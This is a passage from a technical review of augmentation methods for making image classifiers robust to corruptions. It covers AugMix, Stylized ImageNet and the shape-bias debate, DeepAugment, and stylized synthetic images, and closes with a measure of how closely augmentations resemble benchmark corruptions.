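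Toucan is the top class in all three predictions, so a count of errors would show no problem, but the loss still penalises the drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6. Matymov and colleagues set λ to 12, which would make the penalty about 0.65 here, compared with about 0.11 for the ordinary loss on the original. The ordinary loss is still essential, because a network that made the same prediction for every picture would have a divergence of zero.

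AugMix requires three forward passes through the network for each training image instead of one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this overhead as limited. That is fair compared with adversarial training, which they say tends to make training about ten times as long, but the overhead is not negligible. Matymov and colleagues had to halve the number of images in each batch to make room for the extra copies, and one pass over the ImageNet training set took them around 15 hours. They attribute part of the overhead to the image operations. Comparing the original with only one blended picture would take less computation, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it worked less well.

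### The 2019 results

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with AugMix and, separately, with several alternatives. Patch Uniform is Patch Gaussian with uniform noise in place of Gaussian noise, because the test includes Gaussian noise. "Random operations" applies randomly selected AugMix operations without the mixing or the consistency loss. The last column averages the paper's rounded scores for the 12 non-noise corruptions.

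| Training | Clean error | mCE | mCE without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6% | 81% |
| Random operations | 23.6% | 76.1% | 77% |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74.3% | 76% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2% | 73.3% | 74% |
| AutoAugment, reduced | 22.8% | 72.7% | 73% |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4% | 69% |
| AugMix with Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9% | 66% |

AugMix lowered the mCE by 12.2 points and improved accuracy on clean images. It did better than standard training on all 15 corruptions, and the gain was nearly as large with the noise corruptions excluded. The largest improvement was on contrast, where corruption error fell from 79% to 58%, followed by motion blur, from 84% to 66%. The smallest was seven points, on brightness. The reduced AutoAugment did better than AugMix on fog, brightness and pixelation.

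The standard and AugMix figures are both three to four points higher than those usually quoted for ResNet-50, which are 76.7% and 65.3% respectively, so the gain is similar either way. Some of that gain may come from longer training, however. The paper specifies 180 passes over the training images specifically for AugMix and AutoAugment, which suggests that the other networks trained for less time.

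Adding Stylized ImageNet, the repainted training pictures, to AugMix lowered the mCE to 64.9%. (The paper's text gives 64.1%, but the 15 scores in its table average 64.9%.) The combination did worse than AugMix alone on zoom blur, and it raised clean error by 2.8 points, which makes it a poor choice for anyone whose photographs are mostly clean.

AugMix also makes a network's predictions steadier. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, consists of short videos in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by getting brighter. The score is how often the network's prediction changes between frames, relative to AlexNet. AugMix reduced it from 57.2% to 37.4%. Adding Stylized ImageNet made it slightly worse, at 38.9%.

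The gains were even larger on small images. Averaged over four types of network, the error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% to 12.5%, compared with 26.0% for the reduced AutoAugment and 27.2% for adversarial training. Error on clean images hardly changed. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 categories, the error fell from 55.6% to 38.3% with the same settings.

A test with wave patterns, like the one Yin and colleagues used, helps explain why AugMix avoids the losses that come from training with noise. AugMix made a CIFAR-10 network much more robust to medium and fine waves without reducing its robustness to broad ones.

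The paper also reports better calibration. A calibrated network is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On CIFAR-10-C, the average calibration error fell from 23.0% to 8.5%. But the benefit may depend on how the network is trained. When Matymov and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with a modified last layer, the calibration error on ImageNet-C was 0.156 with AugMix and 0.062 with Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels.

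### What each part contributes

AugMix combines random operations, mixing and a consistency loss. Hendrycks and colleagues separated the effects of these parts by training Wide ResNets with and without each one.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| AutoAugment, reduced | 23.9% | 49.6% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
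| Random operations and mixing | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| All three (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The random operations account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C. They also beat AutoAugment, which searches for the best combinations of operations, by almost seven points, even though both use the same reduced set of operations. Variety seems to matter more here than finding the best combination.

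Mixing lowers the error by another 3.9 points without the consistency loss and by 3.5 with it. The loss lowers the error by 2.3 points without mixing and by 1.9 with it, so the two gains are largely additive. If three passes per image take too much compute, mixing alone provides most of the benefit, with an error of 13.1%.

More mixing can make results worse. Adding Mixup to AugMix raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%. The researchers suggest the extra blending produces more images that no longer fit their labels.

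The ImageNet results suggest that this breakdown does not apply to larger images. On ImageNet, random operations alone lowered the mCE by only 4.5 of the 12.2 points. Their mCE of 76.1% was worse than the reduced AutoAugment's 72.7%, whereas on CIFAR random operations did better. Mixing and the consistency loss together probably matter more on ImageNet, but these results do not separate their effects.

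### Tuning AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues say that AugMix needs little tuning, and they report that the mCE changed little when they varied its settings. They checked this on ImageNet-C itself, not on the benchmark's validation corruptions, but picking the best setting would have gained them little.

More recent results from Matymov and colleagues support this. Their method, OPTIMA, learns an augmentation's settings while the network trains. For AugMix, it learned the length of the chains and the distributions of both sets of mixing weights. After ten passes of fine-tuning, the average raw error on ImageNet-C was 60.68%, compared with 61.45% for the standard settings. Clean accuracy rose from 74.71% to 75.33%.

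These gains are small, and both networks have a much higher raw error than the usual AugMix ResNet-50 (51.7%). The recipes differ in several ways, but ten passes may be too few for AugMix to have its full effect.

In another experiment, OPTIMA learned the strength of the operations instead. That network reached an mCE of 68.2% after six passes, worse than the 65.3% the paper quotes for ordinary AugMix. Matymov and colleagues attribute this to the short training, which is plausible given the time each pass took. So far there is little reason to use computation for tuning AugMix when longer training might help more.

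### New tests, including on transformers

The original experiments used only convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer, so they might have responded differently. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, 2026) fine-tuned both kinds of network on ImageNet and averaged each result over five runs.

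| Network and training | Clean error | mCE | mCE without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 25.8% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 23.8% | 83.2% | 81.6% |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16), ordinary | 20.1% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16), AugMix | 17.8% | 62.4% | 60.7% |

AugMix helped the transformer at least as much as the ResNet-50, and both improved by 6.5 points when the noise corruptions were excluded. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a much higher mCE here than the usual 76.7%, so these figures are comparable only with one another.

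On the transformer, however, sharpness-aware minimisation came close to matching AugMix without altering the images. This method searches for network weights that still work well after small changes to them. It lowered the transformer's mCE to 63.9%, with a slightly lower clean error than AugMix, but improved the ResNet-50 by less than one point. An augmentation's lead over other methods on ResNet-50 may therefore be much smaller on a newer network.

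Wiemann and colleagues also combined AugMix with noise training by adding noise to all the images during one pass in every few. With Gaussian noise, the transformer's mCE fell from 62.4% to 60.8%, and its mCE excluding the noise corruptions fell from 60.7% to 59.7%. The improvement is small, but it takes little extra computation because the noise adds no further passes through the network.

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) found that AugMix halved the error on CIFAR-10-C, from 30.5% to 15.2%, but barely changed it on ImageNet-C, from 69.37% to 69.34%. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained it for 50 epochs and ran the ImageNet experiment only once. Their result suggests that AugMix needs a larger network or longer training to produce the gains that others have found on ImageNet.

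Yoo and Yoon tested a theory about why augmentation works. If many of the altered pictures are very close to the original, training has to keep the loss low throughout the area around it. They argue mathematically that this leads to network weights that tolerate small changes, and that a network with such weights should cope better with unfamiliar pictures. AugMix fits the first part of the theory well because m can take any value between 0 and 1, so its pictures lie at many distances from the original, whereas noise of a fixed strength puts nearly all pictures at the same distance. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of AugMix pictures fell within the cutoff distance of 0.5 that Yoo and Yoon chose, compared with 4% for RandAugment, a simplified AutoAugment.

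Closeness does not predict which augmentation works best, though. PixMix mixes training pictures with images such as fractals. Only 0.1% of its pictures were within that distance, yet its error on CIFAR-10-C was 10.6%, lower than AugMix's. On ImageNet, AugMix had about the same share of close pictures as DeepAugment, which alters pictures with a neural network, but DeepAugment's error was more than 12 points lower.

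Researchers have also built on AugMix. *Suppress and Diversify* lists later methods that mix styles, spatial changes or the frequencies in a picture. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with added noise and blends of different training pictures. In late 2025, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* listed NoisyMix as the top method for corrupted CIFAR images on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

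AugMix gives little protection against deliberate attacks. In Yoo and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-10, an attack that limited the change to each pixel fooled the ordinary network 98.5% of the time and the AugMix network 99.6% of the time. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes RobustAugMix, a variant that replaces one of the two blended images in the consistency loss with an adversarial one. On X-ray images, it resisted both noise and attacks and improved accuracy on clean images, but it gave less protection than adversarial training.

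## Altering images with neural networks: Stylized ImageNet and DeepAugment

AugMix alters training pictures with a short list of simple operations. A neural network can alter them in many more ways because it converts a picture into a large set of learned features and then rebuilds the picture from them. Stylized ImageNet uses such a network to repaint photographs in the styles of paintings, while DeepAugment passes photographs through a deliberately damaged network.

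### How style transfer repaints a photograph

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created Stylized ImageNet in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They used adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a fast form of style transfer.

An encoder network first turns the photograph into a stack of feature maps. Each map records how strongly one visual feature, such as a fine diagonal stripe, appears at each position. The average and spread of the values in each map largely describe the picture's style, while the arrangement of high and low values shows where things are. AdaIN replaces the photograph's average and spread with those of a painting and keeps the arrangement:

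AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

Here c is a feature map of the photograph, s is the corresponding map of the painting, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. A decoder network then turns the altered maps back into a picture.

Suppose a map of the photograph has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 at four positions, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new values are 6, 6, 14 and 14. The overall level and contrast now come from the painting, but the last two values are still higher than the first two, which is why large outlines tend to remain.

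Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet image once, at full strength, each to match a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. Each image keeps its label, but the painting is unrelated to that label, so a lemur's fur no longer helps to identify the lemur.

To check that this worked, they trained a network limited to patches of 9×9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, its top five predictions included the correct label for 70.0% of the pictures. On Stylized ImageNet, the figure was 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for a ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures. Small patches are therefore nearly useless for recognising the stylized images, and a network has to combine information from larger areas.

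### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet to test whether networks recognise objects mostly by texture, such as fur or skin. Many researchers had assumed instead that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

The test used 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for this picture, although it had classified the original photograph as a tabby cat. Geirhos and colleagues made the test pictures with a slower type of style transfer, so that a network trained on Stylized ImageNet would not be tested on the technique used to make its training images.

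The score is called shape bias. It counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9% for shape bias, and the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. VGG-16 (17.2%), GoogLeNet (31.2%) and AlexNet (42.9%) also favoured texture. After training on Stylized ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 81%. Its design had not changed, so the texture bias came largely from the training images.

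Shape bias is the percentage of shape choices among the pictures for which a network chose either the correct shape or the correct texture, so a network can have a high shape bias and still be poor at recognising shapes. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the correct shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the correct texture for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. The score leaves out the other 40% of the pictures, for which the network chose neither.

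Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The transferred textures also carried colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background too, so the texture category filled more of the image than the shape category did. Participants in the original study answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

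Burgert and colleagues instead removed one type of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts.

The three figures are hard to compare, however, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the paper's own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison with people is more convincing because people and networks saw the same pictures. On the 6×6 shuffle, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%. The original finding of a large difference between people and the ordinary network therefore holds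 up, but "texture" may be too simple a name for what the network uses.

### Training on stylized pictures, photographs or both

Geirhos and colleagues compared the ordinary ResNet-50 with three versions that had trained on stylized pictures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 76.1% | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Stylized ImageNet only | 60.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
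| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76.7% | 73.8% | 73.1% |

Training on stylized pictures alone did not improve the mCE. It helped with noise and low contrast, but the CE rose from 57% to 79% on brightness, from 77% to 89% on JPEG compression, and from 75% to 89% on defocus blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings add a lot of fine detail and that the network comes to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes.

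This network is more robust in the sense that it loses less accuracy when pictures are corrupted. Its clean accuracy is 16 points lower than the ordinary network's, but its mCE is almost the same. The smaller loss has little practical value, because the network is much worse on clean pictures and no better on corrupted ones.

Training on both sets together worked much better. It lowered the mCE by 7.4 points, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The CE fell on 13 of the 15 corruptions and rose by about a point or less on the other two, zoom blur and brightness. Most of the gain remained when the noise corruptions were excluded.

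Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs afterwards restored clean accuracy to slightly above the ordinary network's, but lost more than half of the gain in mCE. The fine-tuned network had trained for much longer than the ordinary one, which may explain its small advantage on clean images. It was also the best starting point for an object detector.

### Separating shape from style

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to the preference for shape. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb a texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. This would also explain why people cope so well with corrupted pictures.

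Their own figures give some reason for doubt. The network with a shape bias of 81% had a slightly worse mCE than the ordinary one, and AlexNet has nearly twice the shape bias of ResNet-50 but a much worse mCE. However, these networks also differ in clean accuracy, which affects the mCE, so neither comparison is conclusive.

A fairer test needs networks with similar clean accuracy but different degrees of shape bias. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories, and all reached about 87% accuracy on clean images.

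The researchers used edge maps to teach networks shape without style. An edge map is a black-and-white drawing of a picture's outlines, without texture, made by another neural network. They also repainted the edge maps in the styles of paintings and blended these stylized edges in equal parts with the original photographs. The baseline network trained only on ordinary photographs. Every other network trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on a combination of altered pictures and ordinary photographs.

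The table shows how each network classified 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and its average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
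| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

A network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than one trained on stylized photographs, but it was less accurate than the baseline on corrupted images. Repainting the edge maps raised accuracy on those images by almost ten points. The most accurate network gave only 22 shape answers, fewer than any other network trained on altered images.

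Mummadi and colleagues tested whether blending helps regardless of style, using another type of network, DenseNet-121. Blending plain edge maps with photographs raised its accuracy on corruptions from 62.7% to 65.0%, while blending in stylized edges raised it to 79.0%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the styles. Repainting photographs in the style of other training photographs worked almost as well as using the styles of paintings.

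Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. They argue that stylization works because it is a strong augmentation that makes pictures look very different while keeping them fairly close to natural images. An even blend of the photograph and the stylized edges did better than one with too much of either, which fits this explanation.

The pattern also appeared with ResNet-50 and with 200 categories. In the 200-category test, a network trained on edge maps and then on stylized photographs gave more shape-based answers than one trained on stylized photographs alone, but it was less accurate on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%).

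These experiments show that a stronger preference for shape isn't enough to make a network robust. They are weaker evidence about other ways of using shape. A network trained on edge maps learns to detect thin outlines, which noise and blur can also damage. A network that recognised solid forms might do better, but nobody in this debate has trained one without also varying the textures.

Another experiment suggests that an ordinary network already learns many of the features it needs to handle corrupted images but makes little use of them. Mummadi and colleagues froze nearly all of a network's weights and adjusted only the scales and offsets in its normalisation layers, which control how strongly each feature counts. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%, although this is not a fair measure of robustness because they tuned the network on the same corruption they tested it on. The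 same adjustment on stylized pictures doubled the number of images the network classified by shape.

### Other evidence on shape and robustness

Simple augmentations can produce a shape bias without style transfer. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with colour distortion, blur and noise, and with random crops that showed at least 64% of each picture. Small crops often cut off an object's outline, which makes texture the more reliable clue. With stronger augmentation and longer training, the shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, though clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Of the single augmentations, noise raised the shape bias most, to 30.7%. A network trained on noise may therefore show both a higher shape bias and better accuracy on noisy pictures, without the shape bias causing the better accuracy.

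Adversarial training shows that a shape bias does not guarantee robustness to corruptions. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that networks trained to resist attacks on ImageNet have a strong shape bias. Yet in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) report an mCE of 94.0% for a ResNet-50 trained this way, far worse than the 76.7% of an ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarially trained network does worse partly because its error on clean images is 46.2%.

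In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Shape bias did not explain how well the networks generalised overall, and networks with more of it tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. They argue that some earlier studies found links between shape bias and generalisation because they compared networks of different designs.

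Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations on 100 ImageNet categories. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but fell on noise, blur and similar damage. The first trend is partly an artefact of the style tests, which include the images used to measure shape bias. The second is more informative and is the opposite of what the shape explanation predicts.

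Golpayegani and colleagues also found that some augmentations did harm. Elastic distortion lowered average accuracy on the altered test pictures by 3.5 points. Darkening the training pictures helped most, which they attribute to most ImageNet photographs having similar lighting.

Variety of style seems to matter in other tasks too. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applied style transfer to networks that label every pixel of a picture. Using one style per picture hardly improved a convolutional network's robustness to corruptions. Dividing each picture into cells with different styles helped much more, up to 16 cells. A transformer was more robust to begin with, and the augmentation narrowed the gap between the two networks.

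*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) still follows the original explanation, proposing new training methods that aim to increase robustness through shape bias. Such methods may be less necessary for newer networks. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the features of recent transformers separate an object from its background. For several of them, replacing the textures with random ones made no difference.

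The evidence as a whole favours the view of Mummadi and colleagues. A higher shape bias is a poor sign of robustness to corruptions, so someone who wants that robustness should measure it directly.

### DeepAugment: distorting pictures with a damaged network

If stylization works mainly because it is a strong and varied augmentation, a method that neither targets shape nor uses paintings might work as well. Hendrycks and colleagues, some of whom had also developed AugMix, introduced one such method, DeepAugment, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

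DeepAugment starts with two image-to-image networks, CAE and EDSR. CAE is an autoencoder that compresses a picture into a compact code and then reconstructs it. EDSR is a super-resolution network that produces a larger, sharper version of a picture. Both normally keep the content intact. If either network is damaged slightly, its output usually still shows the same subject, but with strange colours, smears or patterns.

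For each of the two networks, the procedure is as follows:

1. Load the network's trained weights.
2. Choose a random set of weight changes and apply them. Some weights might become zero or change sign, and some filters might be flipped or transposed.
3. Pass one training photograph through the network. On the way, apply random changes to the signals between layers, for example by reversing the sign of some values, flipping them or applying an extra convolution.
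4. Save the resulting picture with the photograph's original label.
5. Go on to the next photograph. With a probability of 5%, first reload the trained weights and damage them in a new way.

On average, about 20 photographs in a row share the same damaged weights, but the changes to the signals are new each time. Running the procedure with both networks gives two distorted copies of the whole dataset. The classifier then trains on both copies and the clean photographs, about 3.8 million pictures in total for ImageNet.

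Hendrycks and colleagues did not choose the changes carefully or tune them. Unlike AugMix, which makes new versions of an image each time the classifier sees it, DeepAugment makes its distorted copies in advance. The copies take up storage space, and each image has only two of them throughout training. The program also has to process images one at a time, because all the images in a batch would get the same distortion.

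A variant called Noise2Net avoids both restrictions and needs no trained image network. It uses a small network with random weights, made of four blocks, each of which computes

block(x) = x + ε·f(x)

The function f is a set of random filters, and ε controls the strength of the distortion. The program draws ε between 0.375 and 0.75 and chooses new weights for every batch. Each picture in the batch passes through its own set of filters. Because each block adds its distortion to its input, the original picture remains part of the result.

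Hendrycks and colleagues tested Noise2Net on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where it did slightly better than CAE and EDSR together. What CAE and EDSR learned in training therefore seems unnecessary for that test. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report its score on ImageNet-C, so we don't know whether random networks like Noise2Net would do as well on corruptions.

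### DeepAugment on ImageNet-C

The supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness* gives full results for ResNet-50 in 2020. The last two columns average its rounded scores.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | mCE without noise | Noise family only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 76.7% | 76% | 82% |
| Stylized ImageNet and photographs | 25.4% | 69.3% | 70% | 67% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3% | 65% | 67% |
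| DeepAugment, CAE only | 23.2% | 67.0% | 68% | 60% |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 23.5% | 64.0% | 66% | 56% |
| DeepAugment, both | 23.3% | 60.4% | 63% | 49% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6% | 56% | 45% |

DeepAugment lowered the mCE by 16.3 points and slightly improved clean accuracy. Using both image networks worked better than using either alone, though the classifier also had an extra copy of the dataset to train on.

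DeepAugment's lead over AugMix comes mostly from the noise corruptions. On the full benchmark, DeepAugment is 4.9 points ahead. Without the noise corruptions, the difference is less than two points, and AugMix does better on motion blur, zoom blur and contrast. Someone who expects photographs blurred by camera shake and little noise might reasonably choose AugMix.

The two methods work well together, presumably because they help with different corruptions. Combining them gave lower error than either method alone on every corruption except brightness, where DeepAugment alone was one point better. The combination's mCE was 53.6%, 23 points below the ordinary network's, and the gap remains large when the noise corruptions are excluded. Clean error rose slightly, to 24.2%.

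The combination also helped a larger network, lowering the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 from 66.7% to 44.5%. A ResNeXt-101 trained on about a billion labelled Instagram pictures, with no special augmentation, had a higher mCE of 51.7% but a lower clean error (17.8%, against 20.1% for the network trained with the combination).

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the augmentations as disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions. DeepAugment doesn't run any of the benchmark's corruption programs, but its damaged networks produce such varied pictures that some may resemble the benchmark's images. The results for single corruptions give mixed hints about this. EDSR, which was built to add detail to coarse pictures, might well produce blocky patterns when damaged, and using it alone lowered the CE on pixelation from 77% to 46%. But CAE, a compression network, did not help with JPEG compression, where the CE went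 from 77% to 78%.

They also saw the success of diverse augmentations on ImageNet-R as support for the idea that texture bias harms robustness, since these augmentations often distort textures. But DeepAugment changes colours, edges and textures at once, so its success fits the explanation of Mummadi and colleagues equally well.

### Stylizing synthetic pictures

More recent work combines style transfer with images that a generative model makes from scratch. Such images can easily enlarge a training set, but their textures often look slightly wrong. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (December 2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues reasoned that style transfer could replace the flawed textures and keep the shapes, which are usually good.

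One study used a million synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. About half of the pictures in each pass over the data were synthetic, but the total number was the same as in ordinary training. The study used AdaIN, a style-transfer method, to repaint some of the pictures in the styles of 1,000 paintings, including a larger share of the synthetic pictures than of the real ones. The styles changed from one pass to the next, whereas Stylized ImageNet has one fixed version of each picture. TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each picture, added further variety.

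Stylization worsened the synthetic images' Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of how closely the features of synthetic images match those of real ones, where lower is closer. For CIFAR-100, FID rose from 3.3 to 13.1 when half of the synthetic images were stylized, yet robustness was highest at that setting. FID is therefore a poor guide to which synthetic images are useful for training.

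Siedel and colleagues tested every combination of the three parts. The table gives accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and of TinyImageNet, a set of small images from 200 ImageNet categories.

| Training | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 48.8% | 24.6% |
| Synthetic pictures | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| Stylization | 62.3% | 34.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9% | 39.4% |
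| Synthetic pictures and stylization | 63.7% | 39.2% |
| Synthetic pictures and TrivialAugment | 67.1% | 45.6% |
| Stylization and TrivialAugment | 70.1% | 44.4% |
| All three | 71.6% | 48.0% |

TrivialAugment, stylization and synthetic images all help, but TrivialAugment, the simplest, contributes the most. Adding it to the other two raises accuracy by about eight points on CIFAR-100-C and nine on TinyImageNet-C. The corresponding gains are 4.5 and 2.4 points for stylization, and 1.5 and 3.6 points for synthetic images.

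Siedel and colleagues say that stylization and synthetic pictures complement each other well, but the ablation supports this only in part. If stylization worked mainly by repairing the textures of synthetic pictures, it should help more when they are present. Without TrivialAugment, it helped less, adding 5.5 points on TinyImageNet-C when half the pictures were synthetic, compared with 10.2 when all were real.

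For their best result on CIFAR-10, Siedel and colleagues added noise and random erasing, which covers part of the image, and trained for 600 passes over the data. The network reached 97.01% accuracy on clean images, 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 88.4% on CIFAR-10-C-bar, whose corruptions are unlike those in CIFAR-10-C. NoisyMix, the previous leader on RobustBench, scored 92.78% on CIFAR-10-C, and 92.8% when Siedel and colleagues retrained it for 600 passes.

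The gain was smaller on the unfamiliar corruptions. An ordinary network, trained for half as long, scored 71.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 70.5% on CIFAR-10-C-bar. The full recipe improved those scores by about 22 and 18 points respectively. Most of the improvement carried over, but the 93.54% score on CIFAR-10-C would, by itself, overstate the recipe's robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

The comparison with NoisyMix isn't quite like for like either. NoisyMix builds on AugMix, which leaves out brightness and contrast operations, whereas TrivialAugment includes them, and Siedel and colleagues don't mention restricting them.

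On CIFAR-10, stylized and synthetic images add little to simpler methods. A model trained for 300 epochs using TrivialAugment with noise and random erasing reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and adding stylized and synthetic images raised this to 92.4%. Both figures are the best of three runs. The benefit was much larger on TinyImageNet-C, where accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions rose from 40.3% to 48.4%.

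Style transfer made each pass over CIFAR-100 take 2.7 times as long, compared with 2.1 times for NoisyMix. The method also has several settings to tune. Siedel and colleagues did this in the usual way, by setting aside a fifth of the training pictures for validation, but the diffusion model had been trained on all of them. They point out that its synthetic pictures therefore resemble the validation pictures, which inflates the validation accuracy and makes a large share of synthetic pictures look better than it is. They recommend validating on data that was not used to train the generator.

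## Checking whether augmentations resemble the test corruptions

AugMix and DeepAugment don't run the benchmark's corruption programs during training, but the images they produce may still resemble the test images. Mintun and colleagues developed a way to measure this resemblance and showed that the resemblance can improve a network's score.

### Different operations, similar pictures

Researchers trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each using one type of simple image operation as augmentation. As in AugMix, they randomly altered copies of each image and blended them. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which was not among the training operations. The networks trained on geometric operations, such as shifts, did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better.

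Averaging shifted copies of an image can produce motion blur even though the code contains no blur operation. Suppose a row of five pixels has the values 0, 0, 90, 0 and 0. If one copy is shifted a pixel to the left and another a pixel to the right, averaging both with the original gives 0, 30, 30, 30 and 0. The bright pixel has become a streak, as it would if the camera had moved slightly.

Solarize, a colour operation in AugMix, similarly resembles impulse noise. According to Mintun and colleagues, both add bright pixels to the image, though in different ways.

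Posterize resembles JPEG compression, as Rusak and colleagues noted from a visual comparison, because both can leave flat patches and hard steps in a picture. Their results suggest that posterize is not essential for handling JPEG damage. AugMix, which includes posterize, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on JPEG compression from 53% to 60%, but training on Gaussian noise raised it to 62%.

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) gives an even clearer example. Its augmentation blends random filters, smooth warps and colour changes, but leaves out added noise because most benchmarks forbid it. On a 100-category version of ImageNet-C, the colour changes alone still raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%. Modas and colleagues explain that blending several recoloured copies of a picture can make it look noisy. They also found that blending warped copies can imitate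 zoom blur.

### Measuring the resemblance

Comparing pictures by eye is slow and subjective, and comparing them pixel by pixel would not help much, since two samples of the same noise differ at almost every pixel. Mintun and colleagues instead compare how augmentations and corruptions change a network's internal features. Their measure, the minimal sample distance (MSD), works as follows:

1. Train a network on ordinary images with only the standard augmentation, so that it has not adapted to the operations under comparison.
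2. Pass a picture x through the network and record the values in its last hidden layer, just before the layer that scores the categories. Call this list of numbers f̂(x).
3. Alter the picture with a transform t, record the new values f̂(t(x)), and subtract the old ones. This removes much of what belongs to the subject and leaves the effect of the transform.
4. Average the differences over a fixed set of pictures:

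f(t) = E_x [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

5. Do this for many random samples of the corruption, such as different patterns of impulse noise, and average the results to find the corruption's centre.
6. Do it for many random samples of the augmentation, and find the one closest to that centre:

MSD = min_a ‖ f(a) − E_c[f(c)] ‖

Here a is one sampled augmentation, c is one sample of the corruption, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. For CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues used 100 images, 100 samples of each corruption and 100,000 sampled augmentations. When they repeated the calculation with other images and corruption samples, the distances typically varied by about 5%.

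A more obvious approach is to measure the distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption. Mintun and colleagues call this distance MMD, after maximum mean discrepancy, a standard way to compare two distributions.

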